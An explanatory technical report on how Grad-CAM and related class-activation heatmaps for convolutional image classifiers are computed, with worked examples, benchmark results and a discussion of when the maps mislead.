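# Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad: how gradient-weighted heatmaps are computed, and when they mislead

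## What the heatmaps are built from: feature maps, gradients and class activation mapping

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Each method produces a heatmap, a grid of numbers drawn as colours over the picture, in which high values mark the regions that contributed most to the output. The methods combine numbers from inside the classifier with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to those numbers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ extend a simpler method called class activation mapping (CAM), whose heatmap can be derived in two lines of algebra.

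### From pixels to class scores

These classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks. A colour picture enters such a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters, which are blocks of learned weights, over these grids. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, sums the products and adds another learned number, the bias term (*Convolutional Neural Networks*, notes for Stanford's CS231n course).

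A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, 1 down the right and a bias of −1 detects vertical dark-to-bright edges. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, the products of weights and pixel values sum to 3, and the bias lowers the result to 2. On a uniform patch the products cancel, leaving only the bias of −1. The ReLU function then keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so the 2 stays and the −1 becomes 0. The result at each position is called an activation, and all the activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Filters in later layers take the whole stack of earlier feature maps as input, so they can respond to textures and object parts. In this report, $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, and $A^k_{ij}$ is its activation in row $i$, column $j$.

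Between groups of convolutional layers, most networks shrink the grid. Max pooling replaces each 2×2 block of a feature map with its largest value (1, 0, 5 and 2 become 5), which halves the width and height and saves computation. In VGG-16, a network that recurs throughout the literature on heatmaps, the 3×3 filters preserve the size of the grid, so only the pooling layers change it (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). The input is 224 pixels wide, and four poolings reduce that to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. The last three convolutional layers work at this size, and the final one produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each map is coarse but keeps the layout of the picture, because every step so far has been local. The top-left cell, for example, is still centred on the top-left corner of the picture.

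The next few layers remove the maps' spatial layout. A fifth pooling reduces the maps to 7 by 7, and the network flattens all 25,088 numbers into one list for three fully connected layers. Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of every input, plus a bias, so position no longer has any special role. The last of the three layers produces 1,000 class scores, also called logits, one for each class in the ImageNet image dataset. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

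The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation measures how much the score changes for a small change in that activation. If raising one activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the "cat" score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. A single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every activation, bias and pixel, so there is no need to test each change separately.

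### Why pixel gradients disappoint

The most direct heatmap is the gradient at each pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls it a sensitivity map, which shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. It takes little computation and has the full resolution of the picture, but it usually looks like scattered specks.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can jump when a tiny change in the input switches a ReLU on or off. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats these jumps as artifacts, since the images on either side of a jump can look identical and receive the same class. Downsampling can add a regular pattern to the gradient. When a convolution moves in steps of more than one cell, the backward pass inserts zeros between the gradient values, and *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*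 (2026) points out that periodic artifacts can remain after the next filter spreads those values out. Gradients can also miss features that matter. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has levelled off around that input.

Specks in a pixel gradient may mark pixels the network does depend on, but they can also appear where the image holds no information about the class. Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* by replacing the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 pictures, with a 10×10 square of random noise. They trained a network on these images, and its accuracy barely changed, yet its pixel gradients were not zero in the corner. Those gradients were not wrong, because changing the noise would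 have changed the score a little. But a gradient conveys sensitivity rather than importance, as *Understanding CNNs from excitations* (2022) points out. Kim and colleagues caution that their result does not make every speck irrelevant.

Their own explanation is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, so gradients flow back through those features too. They also compared gradients at successive layers and found that noise accumulates during the backward pass. An irrelevant region may have a fairly small gradient in the late layers, but each earlier layer multiplies it again. This is a good reason to stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels.

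*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that pixel-level maps for different classes are nearly identical, a defect that matters more than noise to anyone asking "why this class?" In a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps mark much the same edges. A useful heatmap should be class-discriminative, meaning that it changes with the class and marks only the evidence for that class. However, the two maps printed in the paper come from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that this variant partly reconstructs the input picture regardless of the decision. The evidence against plain gradients is therefore weaker than that against Guided Backpropagation, though plain gradients still have the noise problem.

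Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer instead. They expected it to offer the best compromise because its channels respond to things like object parts, which separate classes better than edges do, and it still keeps the positions that the fully connected layers discard. Its resolution is low, however, with only 196 cells in VGG-16 for a picture of 50,176 pixels.

### Class activation mapping

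*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015, usually cited by its 2016 conference date) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that end in two simple steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map from the last convolutional layer with its mean, so a map with cells 4, 0, 0 and 0 becomes the number 1. One linear layer then turns these means into class scores.

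Write $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, $b^c$ for the bias of that class and $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map. The class score $y^c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

This is a sum over channels of a sum over cells. The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total, so they can change places:

$$y^c = b^c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \right).$$

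The expression in brackets now has one value for each cell of the grid. That is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The weight $w_k^c$ acts here as a channel weight, a single number that multiplies a whole feature map before the maps are added together.

For example, a network might have two channels and a 2×2 grid. The first feature map has 4 in its top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second has zeros in its top row and 2 in both bottom cells, so each has a mean of 1. With channel weights of 3 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the score is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The class activation map has 12 and 0 in its top row and −2 in both bottom cells, which shows that the top-left cell raised the score and the bottom row lowered it. The map's mean is 2, and adding the bias gives 2.5 again.

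So the cells of a class activation map account for the whole score except the bias, which belongs to no location. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. They also wrote the pooling step as a plain sum, without the factor $1/Z$, so the cells add up to the score directly. Dropping the factor leaves the picture unchanged because it multiplies every cell by the same constant.

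To make a map for another class, one keeps the same feature maps and uses that class's weights. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat part below. The maps also located objects reasonably well. ImageNet's localization test gives a network five guesses to name the right class and draw a box that matches the labelled object. Boxes drawn from CAM on a modified VGG network failed on 45.1% of images, against 51.5% for boxes drawn from pixel gradients on the original network. This test measures localization, the overlap between a heatmap and the labelled object. Localization differs from faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model used, because a model can recognise a boat by the water around it.

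CAM needs one weight per channel and class, and those weights exist only if a single linear layer follows the pooling. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify it. They removed everything after its last convolutional layer, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million images. The share of pictures for which the network's first choice was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For the older network AlexNet, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers. The heatmap also explains the modified network rather than the original, which is a problem for someone who wants to know why the original VGG-16 made a mistake.

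### From a small grid to a picture

A 14×14 map must be enlarged to the size of the photograph before it can be overlaid. For VGG-16, the enlargement is sixteenfold in each direction. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages, so the value halfway between a cell of 0 and a cell of 8 is 4. This step produces the smooth blobs typical of these heatmaps, and their soft edges contain no information about the object's outline.

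Normalization then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 so that software can assign colours. A common method subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. It turns the values in the toy map above from 12, 0, −2 and −2 into 1, 0.14, 0 and 0, so a cell that contributed nothing to the score gets a faint tint. Setting negative values to zero first gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, but hides the evidence against the class. Both methods discard the original scale. A map whose largest value was 0.2 looks as vivid as one whose largest value was 20, so a reader cannot tell from the colours which of two pictures, or which of two classes, had the stronger evidence. Drawing a box also requires choosing a threshold. Zhou and colleagues kept the regions above 20% of the map's maximum, and a different threshold would give a different box.

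Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell corresponds to the patch of picture directly beneath it. In VGG-16 that patch is 16 pixels wide. The cell's receptive field, the region of the picture that can influence its value at all, is far larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for its width:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1) \prod_{m<l} s_m,$$

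where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_m$ is the step size of each earlier layer $m$. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this comes to 196 pixels, nearly the full width of a 224-pixel picture and about 150 times the area of the patch. For the final feature maps of ResNet-50, a deeper and more recent network, the same authors give 483 pixels, which is more than the whole picture.

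Despite these numbers, the assumption is partly justified. The same derivation puts the centre of each VGG-16 receptive field exactly at the centre of the patch beneath the cell, and pixels near the centre have more influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a central pixel reaches the cell along many paths through the filters, while a pixel at the edge has very few. They proved for simplified networks that influence falls off roughly as a bell curve, and that the region with substantial influence becomes a smaller fraction of the receptive field as layers are added. However, their proofs and cleanest measurements concern networks with uniform or random weights, and they found that training enlarges the influential region. A bright cell is therefore decent evidence that something near that spot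 mattered, but its value could still come from something a hundred pixels away.

Grad-CAM removes CAM's other limitation, its need for a particular kind of network. It replaces the learned weight $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score over channel $k$, which exists in any convolutional network that allows a backward pass. Grad-CAM++ gives the gradients in different cells different weights before combining them into a channel weight. FullGrad uses gradients from the whole network. It multiplies each bias term by the gradient of the output with respect to that term, then adds these products, layer by layer, to a term for the input pixels. The total equals the output exactly.

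## Computing a Grad-CAM map step by step

Grad-CAM takes a trained convolutional network, an image, a target class and one of the network's convolutional layers, usually the last. The target class does not have to be the one the network scores highest.

### The procedure

The first step is an ordinary forward pass. The software saves the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer, taken after that layer's ReLU, and the score $y^c$ of the chosen class, taken before softmax. VGG-16's 512 feature maps contain 100,352 activations.

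A backward pass then computes the gradient of that score with respect to each activation in the chosen layer. It starts with a 1 at the chosen class and a 0 at every other class, then works back through the later layers and stops at the chosen layer. This produces 512 grids of gradients, each the same size as the matching feature map.

Next, Grad-CAM replaces each grid of gradients with its mean. This is global average pooling again, applied to gradients instead of activations, and the result is the channel weight:

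$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The fraction inside the sum is the gradient for one cell, and $Z$ is the number of cells. If all 196 activations in one channel rose by 0.01, the score would change by about 0.01 × 196 × $\alpha_k^c$. The weight therefore reflects the effect of the channel as a whole and does not show where in the grid the gradients were large. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a "partial linearization" of the network after the chosen layer, because it treats the later layers as a weighted sum, with weights that hold only near this one picture.

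Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its channel weight, adds up the results cell by cell and applies a ReLU to the total:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The activations have already passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative, and the sign of each term depends only on the channel weight. A channel with a negative weight lowers the map wherever that channel is active. The final ReLU is applied once, to the sum over channels, so a cell stays above zero only if the positive contributions there outweigh the negative ones. Selvaraju and colleagues added this ReLU because they wanted the map to show only features that raise the chosen score, and they expected negative cells to belong to objects of other classes.

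The last step enlarges and rescales the small map, as in CAM. The whole procedure needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, typically about a tenth of the computation needed to cover patches of the picture one by one and rerun the network each time. The steps have not changed since 2016, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the same ones.

Software differs in the details, so two people can get different pictures from the same network and formula. Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch framework, leaves out the final ReLU by default and returns signed values. In its version of Guided Grad-CAM, a method described below, it enlarges the map by copying the nearest cell, which gives blocks instead of smooth blobs.

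The map is blank when the weighted sum is zero or negative in every cell. A reply in *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about such a case, suggests that the gradients may be mostly negative because the output has levelled off. It recommends inspecting the activations and gradients separately.

### A four-cell example

Suppose the chosen layer has two channels and a 2×2 grid, with these activations:

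$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradients of the class score are

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix} -6 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To keep the arithmetic exact, we assume the score is linear in the activations, with no bias. The score is then the sum of each activation times its own gradient. Only two of the eight products are nonzero, so the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 14.

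The channel weights are the means of the two gradient grids:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{4 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} = 1, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{-6 + 2 + 0 + 0}{4} = -1.$$

The weighted sum is therefore $A^1 - A^2$, and the ReLU removes its right-hand column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map peaks in the bottom-left cell, even though both gradients there are zero and changing that cell's activations would not change the score. The peak appears because averaging spreads the top-left gradient of 4 over the whole first channel, which is most active at the bottom left.

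### Where Grad-CAM and CAM agree

On a network built for CAM, this problem cannot arise. The score there is a bias plus the sum of each channel's mean times its weight $w_k^c$, so raising any single activation in channel $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w_k^c / Z$ times that amount. The gradient is the same in every cell of the channel, and so is its mean:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot Z \cdot \frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

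Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is thus the class activation map divided by $Z$. In the earlier example with channel weights of 3 and −1, the gradients are 0.75 throughout the first channel and −0.25 throughout the second. The weighted sums are 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, a quarter of the CAM values of 12, 0, −2 and −2. Rescaling for display removes the constant factor, so the only visible difference is that Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero.

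GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, already ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Selvaraju and colleagues report identical localization errors for CAM and Grad-CAM on it, 60.09% with one guess at the class and 49.34% with five, which is consistent with the algebra.

The match depends on each channel having the same gradient in every cell, because only then does averaging lose nothing. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the feature maps, and the gradient generally varies from cell to cell. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) calls Grad-CAM a "gradient-based proxy" for the network's decision mechanism rather than a direct readout of it. That description fits VGG-16, but on a CAM-type network the map before the ReLU is a direct readout, because its cells add up to the score apart from the bias.

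### What the ablations show

Selvaraju and colleagues ran several ablations, each changing one part of the method and measuring the effect on ImageNet's localization test. They counted a picture as an error if the network's top prediction was the wrong class or the box drawn from the heatmap missed the object. The table gives their results for the main variants, along with the map each variant produces in the four-cell example.

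| Variant | Localization error, one guess | Map in the example (top row; bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% | 2, 0; 4, 0 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% | 2, −3; 4, −1 |
| Absolute value of each gradient | 58.19% | 2, 6; 4, 2 |
| Largest gradient instead of the mean | 59.96% | 8, 6; 16, 2 |

Removing the ReLU did far more damage than any of the other changes. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that negative values mark confusion with other classes in the picture, but this cannot fully explain the result. In their localization test they drew boxes around the cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and a negative cell falls below that threshold with or without a ReLU. The likely cause is rescaling. If the software subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, the example's map without the ReLU becomes 0.71 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0.29 in the bottom row.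 The bottom-right cell, which was negative, now passes the 15% threshold, and the box grows from the left column to the whole grid. The result is therefore a good reason to remove negative values before rescaling and thresholding, but weaker evidence that the negative values themselves mislead.

Taking the absolute value of each gradient improved the test score by about 1.5 points. This makes every channel weight positive or zero, so the map marks anything the class score is sensitive to, whether it raises or lowers that score. In the example, all four cells light up. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signs because the maps looked slightly worse without them and most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class. In such a picture, a map that marks every object does as well as one that marks only the right object. A variant can therefore do better on this test by covering the object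 more fully, even if it explains the class less well.

Replacing the mean gradient with the largest one changed the localization result by only 0.31 points. The two rules can still produce very different weights for a single image. In the example, the second channel's mean gradient is −1 but its largest is 2, so its weight changes from negative to positive. Selvaraju and colleagues prefer the mean because a maximum is more sensitive to noise.

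Two further ablations changed the backward pass. Normally, a gradient stops at any ReLU that was off during the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative gradients, and using its rule lowered the error slightly, to 59.14%. Deconvolution, an older visualization method, blocks negative gradients but ignores which ReLUs were off, and its rule raised the error to 83.95%. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from the Deconvolution result that negative gradients carry important information about the class. But the Guided rule also blocks negative gradients and did not raise the error, so the increase more likely comes from ignoring which ReLUs were off. The paper's sample pictures support the conclusion better, because the Guided rule made those maps less class-discriminative.

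### Guided Grad-CAM and the negated map

A 14×14 Grad-CAM map can locate a cat but is too coarse to show its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in both maps. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

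The class information in this picture comes from Grad-CAM, and the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps look nearly the same for every class. Crisp stripes therefore do not show that the stripes raised the "tiger cat" score. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) averaged Guided Backpropagation maps over copies of a picture at different stages of dimming to black, and found that adding more copies did not improve localization. It conjectures that the method just marks edges, which stay in the same place as a picture dims. Randomization tests, which compare maps before and after replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, can expose this kind of failure.

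Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a "counterfactual" map of the regions that count against a class. They reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging, which reverses the sign of every channel weight. The map contains the cells that were negative before the ordinary ReLU, with their signs flipped, so it needs no second backward pass. In the four-cell example, the top row is 0 and 3, and the bottom row is 0 and 1.

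Removing what lies in these regions can lower the class score, although Selvaraju and colleagues say it would make the model more confident in the class. In the example, the counterfactual map peaks at the top right, where the second channel has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2. Setting that activation to zero would lower the score from 14 to 8.

### Boxes and pointing

The main localization results come from the 2015 ImageNet challenge, ILSVRC-15. Selvaraju and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16, kept the cells above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They compared these boxes with published results for CAM and pixel gradients, and with c-MWP, a method that traces a class score back through the network by a probabilistic winner-take-all rule. The table's last column is the share of images with both the class and the box correct, divided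 by the share with the class correct.

| Method | Wrong class, one guess | Wrong class or box, one guess | Wrong class or box, five guesses | Box right when the first guess was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.38% | 56.51% | 46.41% | 62.5% |
| CAM (modified VGG) | 33.40% | 57.20% | 45.14% | 64.3% |
| Pixel gradients | 30.38% | 61.12% | 51.46% | 55.8% |
| c-MWP | 30.38% | 70.92% | 63.04% | 41.8% |

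Grad-CAM's error was 0.69 points lower than CAM's with one guess and 1.27 points higher with five. Its advantage with one guess seems to come from the classifier. The unmodified VGG-16 predicted the right class more often than the network retrained for CAM, but among pictures with the right class, CAM's boxes were correct slightly more often. The 0.69-point margin is also small compared with the effect of incidental choices. Switching from the ten crops per picture used here to the one used in the ablations was enough to raise Grad-CAM's error from 56.51% to 59.65%.

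Grad-CAM compares less well on AlexNet. Selvaraju and colleagues report errors of 68.3% with one guess and 56.6% with five, far lower than c-MWP's 92.6% and 89.2%, but they list no CAM result for this network. Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported 67.19% and 52.16% for CAM on a modified AlexNet, even though that network was a considerably worse classifier. Their boxes from pixel gradients also had lower errors than Grad-CAM's, at 65.17% and 52.64%. Grad-CAM's practical advantage is that it needs no retraining, and on VGG-16 its boxes were about as good as CAM's.

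All such figures depend on the choice of threshold. *Region-CAM* (2025) used 35% of the maximum in a more recent comparison that included Grad-CAM, and reported that the threshold influenced the results. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* argues that any fixed threshold is misleading, because the best one depends heavily on the data and the network. When it gave each method its best threshold and did not penalize wrong classes, methods published after CAM did not significantly improve on CAM, though the comparison did not include Grad-CAM. A control that always marked the centre of the picture scored 48.9% on ImageNet, against 62.4% for CAM, so a good part of a localization score may reflect where photographers place their subjects.

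Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class. Replacing CAM maps with Grad-CAM maps in an existing training method raised the overlap between predicted and labelled regions from 44.6 to 49.6 on a 100-point scale. In one failed case, the segmentation covered people's faces but missed their clothes, perhaps because faces were the most useful evidence for "person". That map may have been faithful to the network even though it outlined the person poorly. In another, the segmentation missed the thin frames of bicycles, which a 14×14 grid can hardly represent.

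The pointing game checks whether a map's highest point falls on an object of the named class, so it needs no threshold for drawing boxes. The original version tests only classes present in the image, so it doesn't penalize a method that would highlight a zebra when given the class "bird" in an image without birds. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made maps for the network's five most likely classes, let each method reject a class if its map's maximum was too low, and counted correct rejections as hits. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. This version depends on each map's maximum value, which rescaling to the range 0 to 1 would erase.

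Pointing is also easy when the targets are near the centre of the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the targets were edited regions of pictures, and none of thirteen explanation methods beat the best trivial control. The paper attributes this to the edits tending to be near the centre. A pointing score therefore needs to be reported with such a control, and the comparison with c-MWP does not include one.

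Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, one with tiny changes designed to fool the network. The image showed a cat and a dog, but VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Grad-CAM still located both animals when computed for their classes. The researchers take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. It also means that a vivid map for a class doesn't show that the network gives that class a high probability.

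### What people could read from the maps

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both tested Guided Grad-CAM, so neither is direct evidence about the plain, blurred Grad-CAM map.

The first study tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. It used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of labelled pictures, that contained objects of exactly two classes. For each map they saw, the 43 workers chose which of the two classes it was for. Each method had 90 pairs of picture and class, and each map received nine ratings. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so Guided Backpropagation gave them no useful information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM helped, but workers still chose wrongly almost 40% of the time. Multiplying a Deconvolution map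 by Grad-CAM raised accuracy less, from 53.33% to 60.37% in the journal version.

In the second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate, but the study used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could judge only by the maps. The scale ran from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

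Workers could pick out the better network with either method, and Guided Grad-CAM added a modest gain of about a quarter of a point. Guided Backpropagation led people to favour the right network even though it had given them no information about the class in the first study. They may have been responding to how tidy the maps looked. If so, tidier maps from the less accurate network would have misled them.

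### Agreement with occlusion

The most direct test of faithfulness compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps. To make an occlusion map, researchers cover a patch of the picture, run the network again and record how much the class score changes, then repeat this across the picture. The map measures the network's response to a real change in its input, though it depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

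They then calculated the rank correlation between the two kinds of map, which is 1 if both rank the regions in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average over 2,510 PASCAL pictures was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than earlier methods.

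That ranking may be right, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Grad-CAM and the occlusion map would agree on which of two randomly chosen regions of a picture mattered more roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The brightest area of a single Grad-CAM map will often not be the area whose removal would most change the score.

Some of the disagreement may come from the coarse grid. *NObSP* (2026) tested Grad-CAM and three other CAM-family methods on a related pixel-level measure, and all four scored near zero. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the measure and such coarse maps, and uses a region-level measure for its main comparison. The correlation of 0.254 from PASCAL also does not carry over to every network and task. On a network that answers questions about pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues found a correlation with occlusion of 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for Guided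 Backpropagation.

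## Choosing the class score and the layer, in convolutional networks and in transformers

Grad-CAM users must choose which output to take the gradient of and at which layer to stop the backward pass. Either choice can completely change the heatmap for the same network and picture. Vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, require further choices because they have no feature maps in the original sense.

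### Logit or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit, the class score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found software that uses the probability after softmax instead. The derivative of softmax shows how the two differ. If $y^d$ is the logit of any class $d$ and $p^d$ is its probability, then

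$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^c} = p^c(1-p^c), \qquad \frac{\partial p^c}{\partial y^d} = -p^c p^d \quad \text{for } d \neq c.$$

In the earlier softmax example, the three classes have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first class's probability rises at a rate of 0.22 as its own logit increases, and falls at rates of 0.16 and 0.06 as the other two increase. These rates cancel, so raising all three logits by the same amount doesn't change that probability.

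By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to an activation $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A} = p^c \sum_{d \neq c} p^d \left( \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} - \frac{\partial y^d}{\partial A} \right).$$

Each term compares the chosen class with one competing class, and the most probable competitors get the most weight. An activation that raises the "cat" and "dog" logits equally has a positive gradient for the "cat" logit but adds nothing to the term that compares cat with dog.

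The same relation holds for whole Grad-CAM maps before the final ReLU, because averaging gradients and adding up channels preserve sums and differences. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) states as a theorem that the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. With only two classes, each probability map is therefore the negative of the other, so anything that counts for one class counts equally against the other.

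The gradient of the probability also shrinks when the network is confident. The factor $p^c(1-p^c)$ peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, and falls to about 0.0001 when the probability is 0.9999. This shrinkage alone doesn't change the displayed heatmap, because rescaling removes any factor that all cells share. But tiny gradients are more vulnerable to rounding errors, and some programs add a small constant to the divisor when rescaling, to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁷, a map whose largest value is 10⁻⁹ has a peak brightness of only 0.01 and looks blank.

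Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and could barely see a difference in their Grad-CAM example. The heatmaps should be identical after rescaling, because the gradient of $\log p^c$ is the gradient of $p^c$ divided by $p^c$.

Logits have a different weakness. Softmax depends only on the differences between them, so adding the same amount $t$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

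$$\frac{e^{y^c+t}}{\sum_d e^{y^d+t}} = \frac{e^t e^{y^c}}{e^t \sum_d e^{y^d}} = p^c.$$

The amount $t$ can depend on the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding such a function to every logit still leaves the training loss unchanged, but adds the function's gradient to the gradient of each logit.

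A logit-based Grad-CAM map can change even when the class probabilities don't, as the four-cell example from the previous section shows. Its two channel weights were 1 and −1, and its map had 2 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. Suppose we add eight times the second channel's top-right activation to every class's logit. That activation is 3, so every logit rises by 24 and every probability stays the same. But the second channel's mean gradient rises from −1 to (−6 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. The map becomes 2 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 1 in the bottom row, so it now highlights the right-hand column, which was blank before. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a VGG-19 network in a similar way, and its logit-based Grad-CAM maps changed drastically while its outputs and probability-based maps did not.

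Srinivas and Fleuret's conclusion that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own" seems too strong for ordinary networks, and they ask why these gradients usually look sensible. They hypothesize that a logit also reflects how typical the picture is of its class. In experiments on small photographs, training that strengthened this link made pixel gradients more structured and informative. If they are right, a logit map for "cat" partly shows what makes the picture look like a cat, which may differ from what separates it from a dog.

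Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because the training loss depends on the logits only through them, but they think logits may work better for Grad-CAM because of the shrinking gradients. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found in experiments that CAM-based methods tended to perform better on probabilities. Neither choice is a safe default, so it makes sense to compute both maps. A large difference between the maps suggests that much of the highlighted evidence also supports other classes.

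### Comparing the class with a chosen alternative

A contrastive target makes the comparison explicit. For a class $c$ and a similar class $d$, the user can take the gradient of

$$y^c - \gamma y^d,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. *Finer-CAM* (2025) applies this idea to classes that look alike, such as related species. Ordinary CAM methods highlight everything that raises the target's logit, including features that the similar classes share, and these can drown out the small details that tell them apart. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, describe Finer-CAM as a change to the target itself.

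Suppose two bird species have the same body but different wing markings. The logit map for the first species has a value of 5 on the body and 3 on the wing, and the map for the second has 5 and 0. With $\gamma = 0$, the body is brightest. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first species' values become 2.5 and 3, and with $\gamma = 1$ they become 0 and 3, so only the wing remains. The body may still matter a lot to the network even when it vanishes from the map, for instance in ruling out every class that is not a bird.

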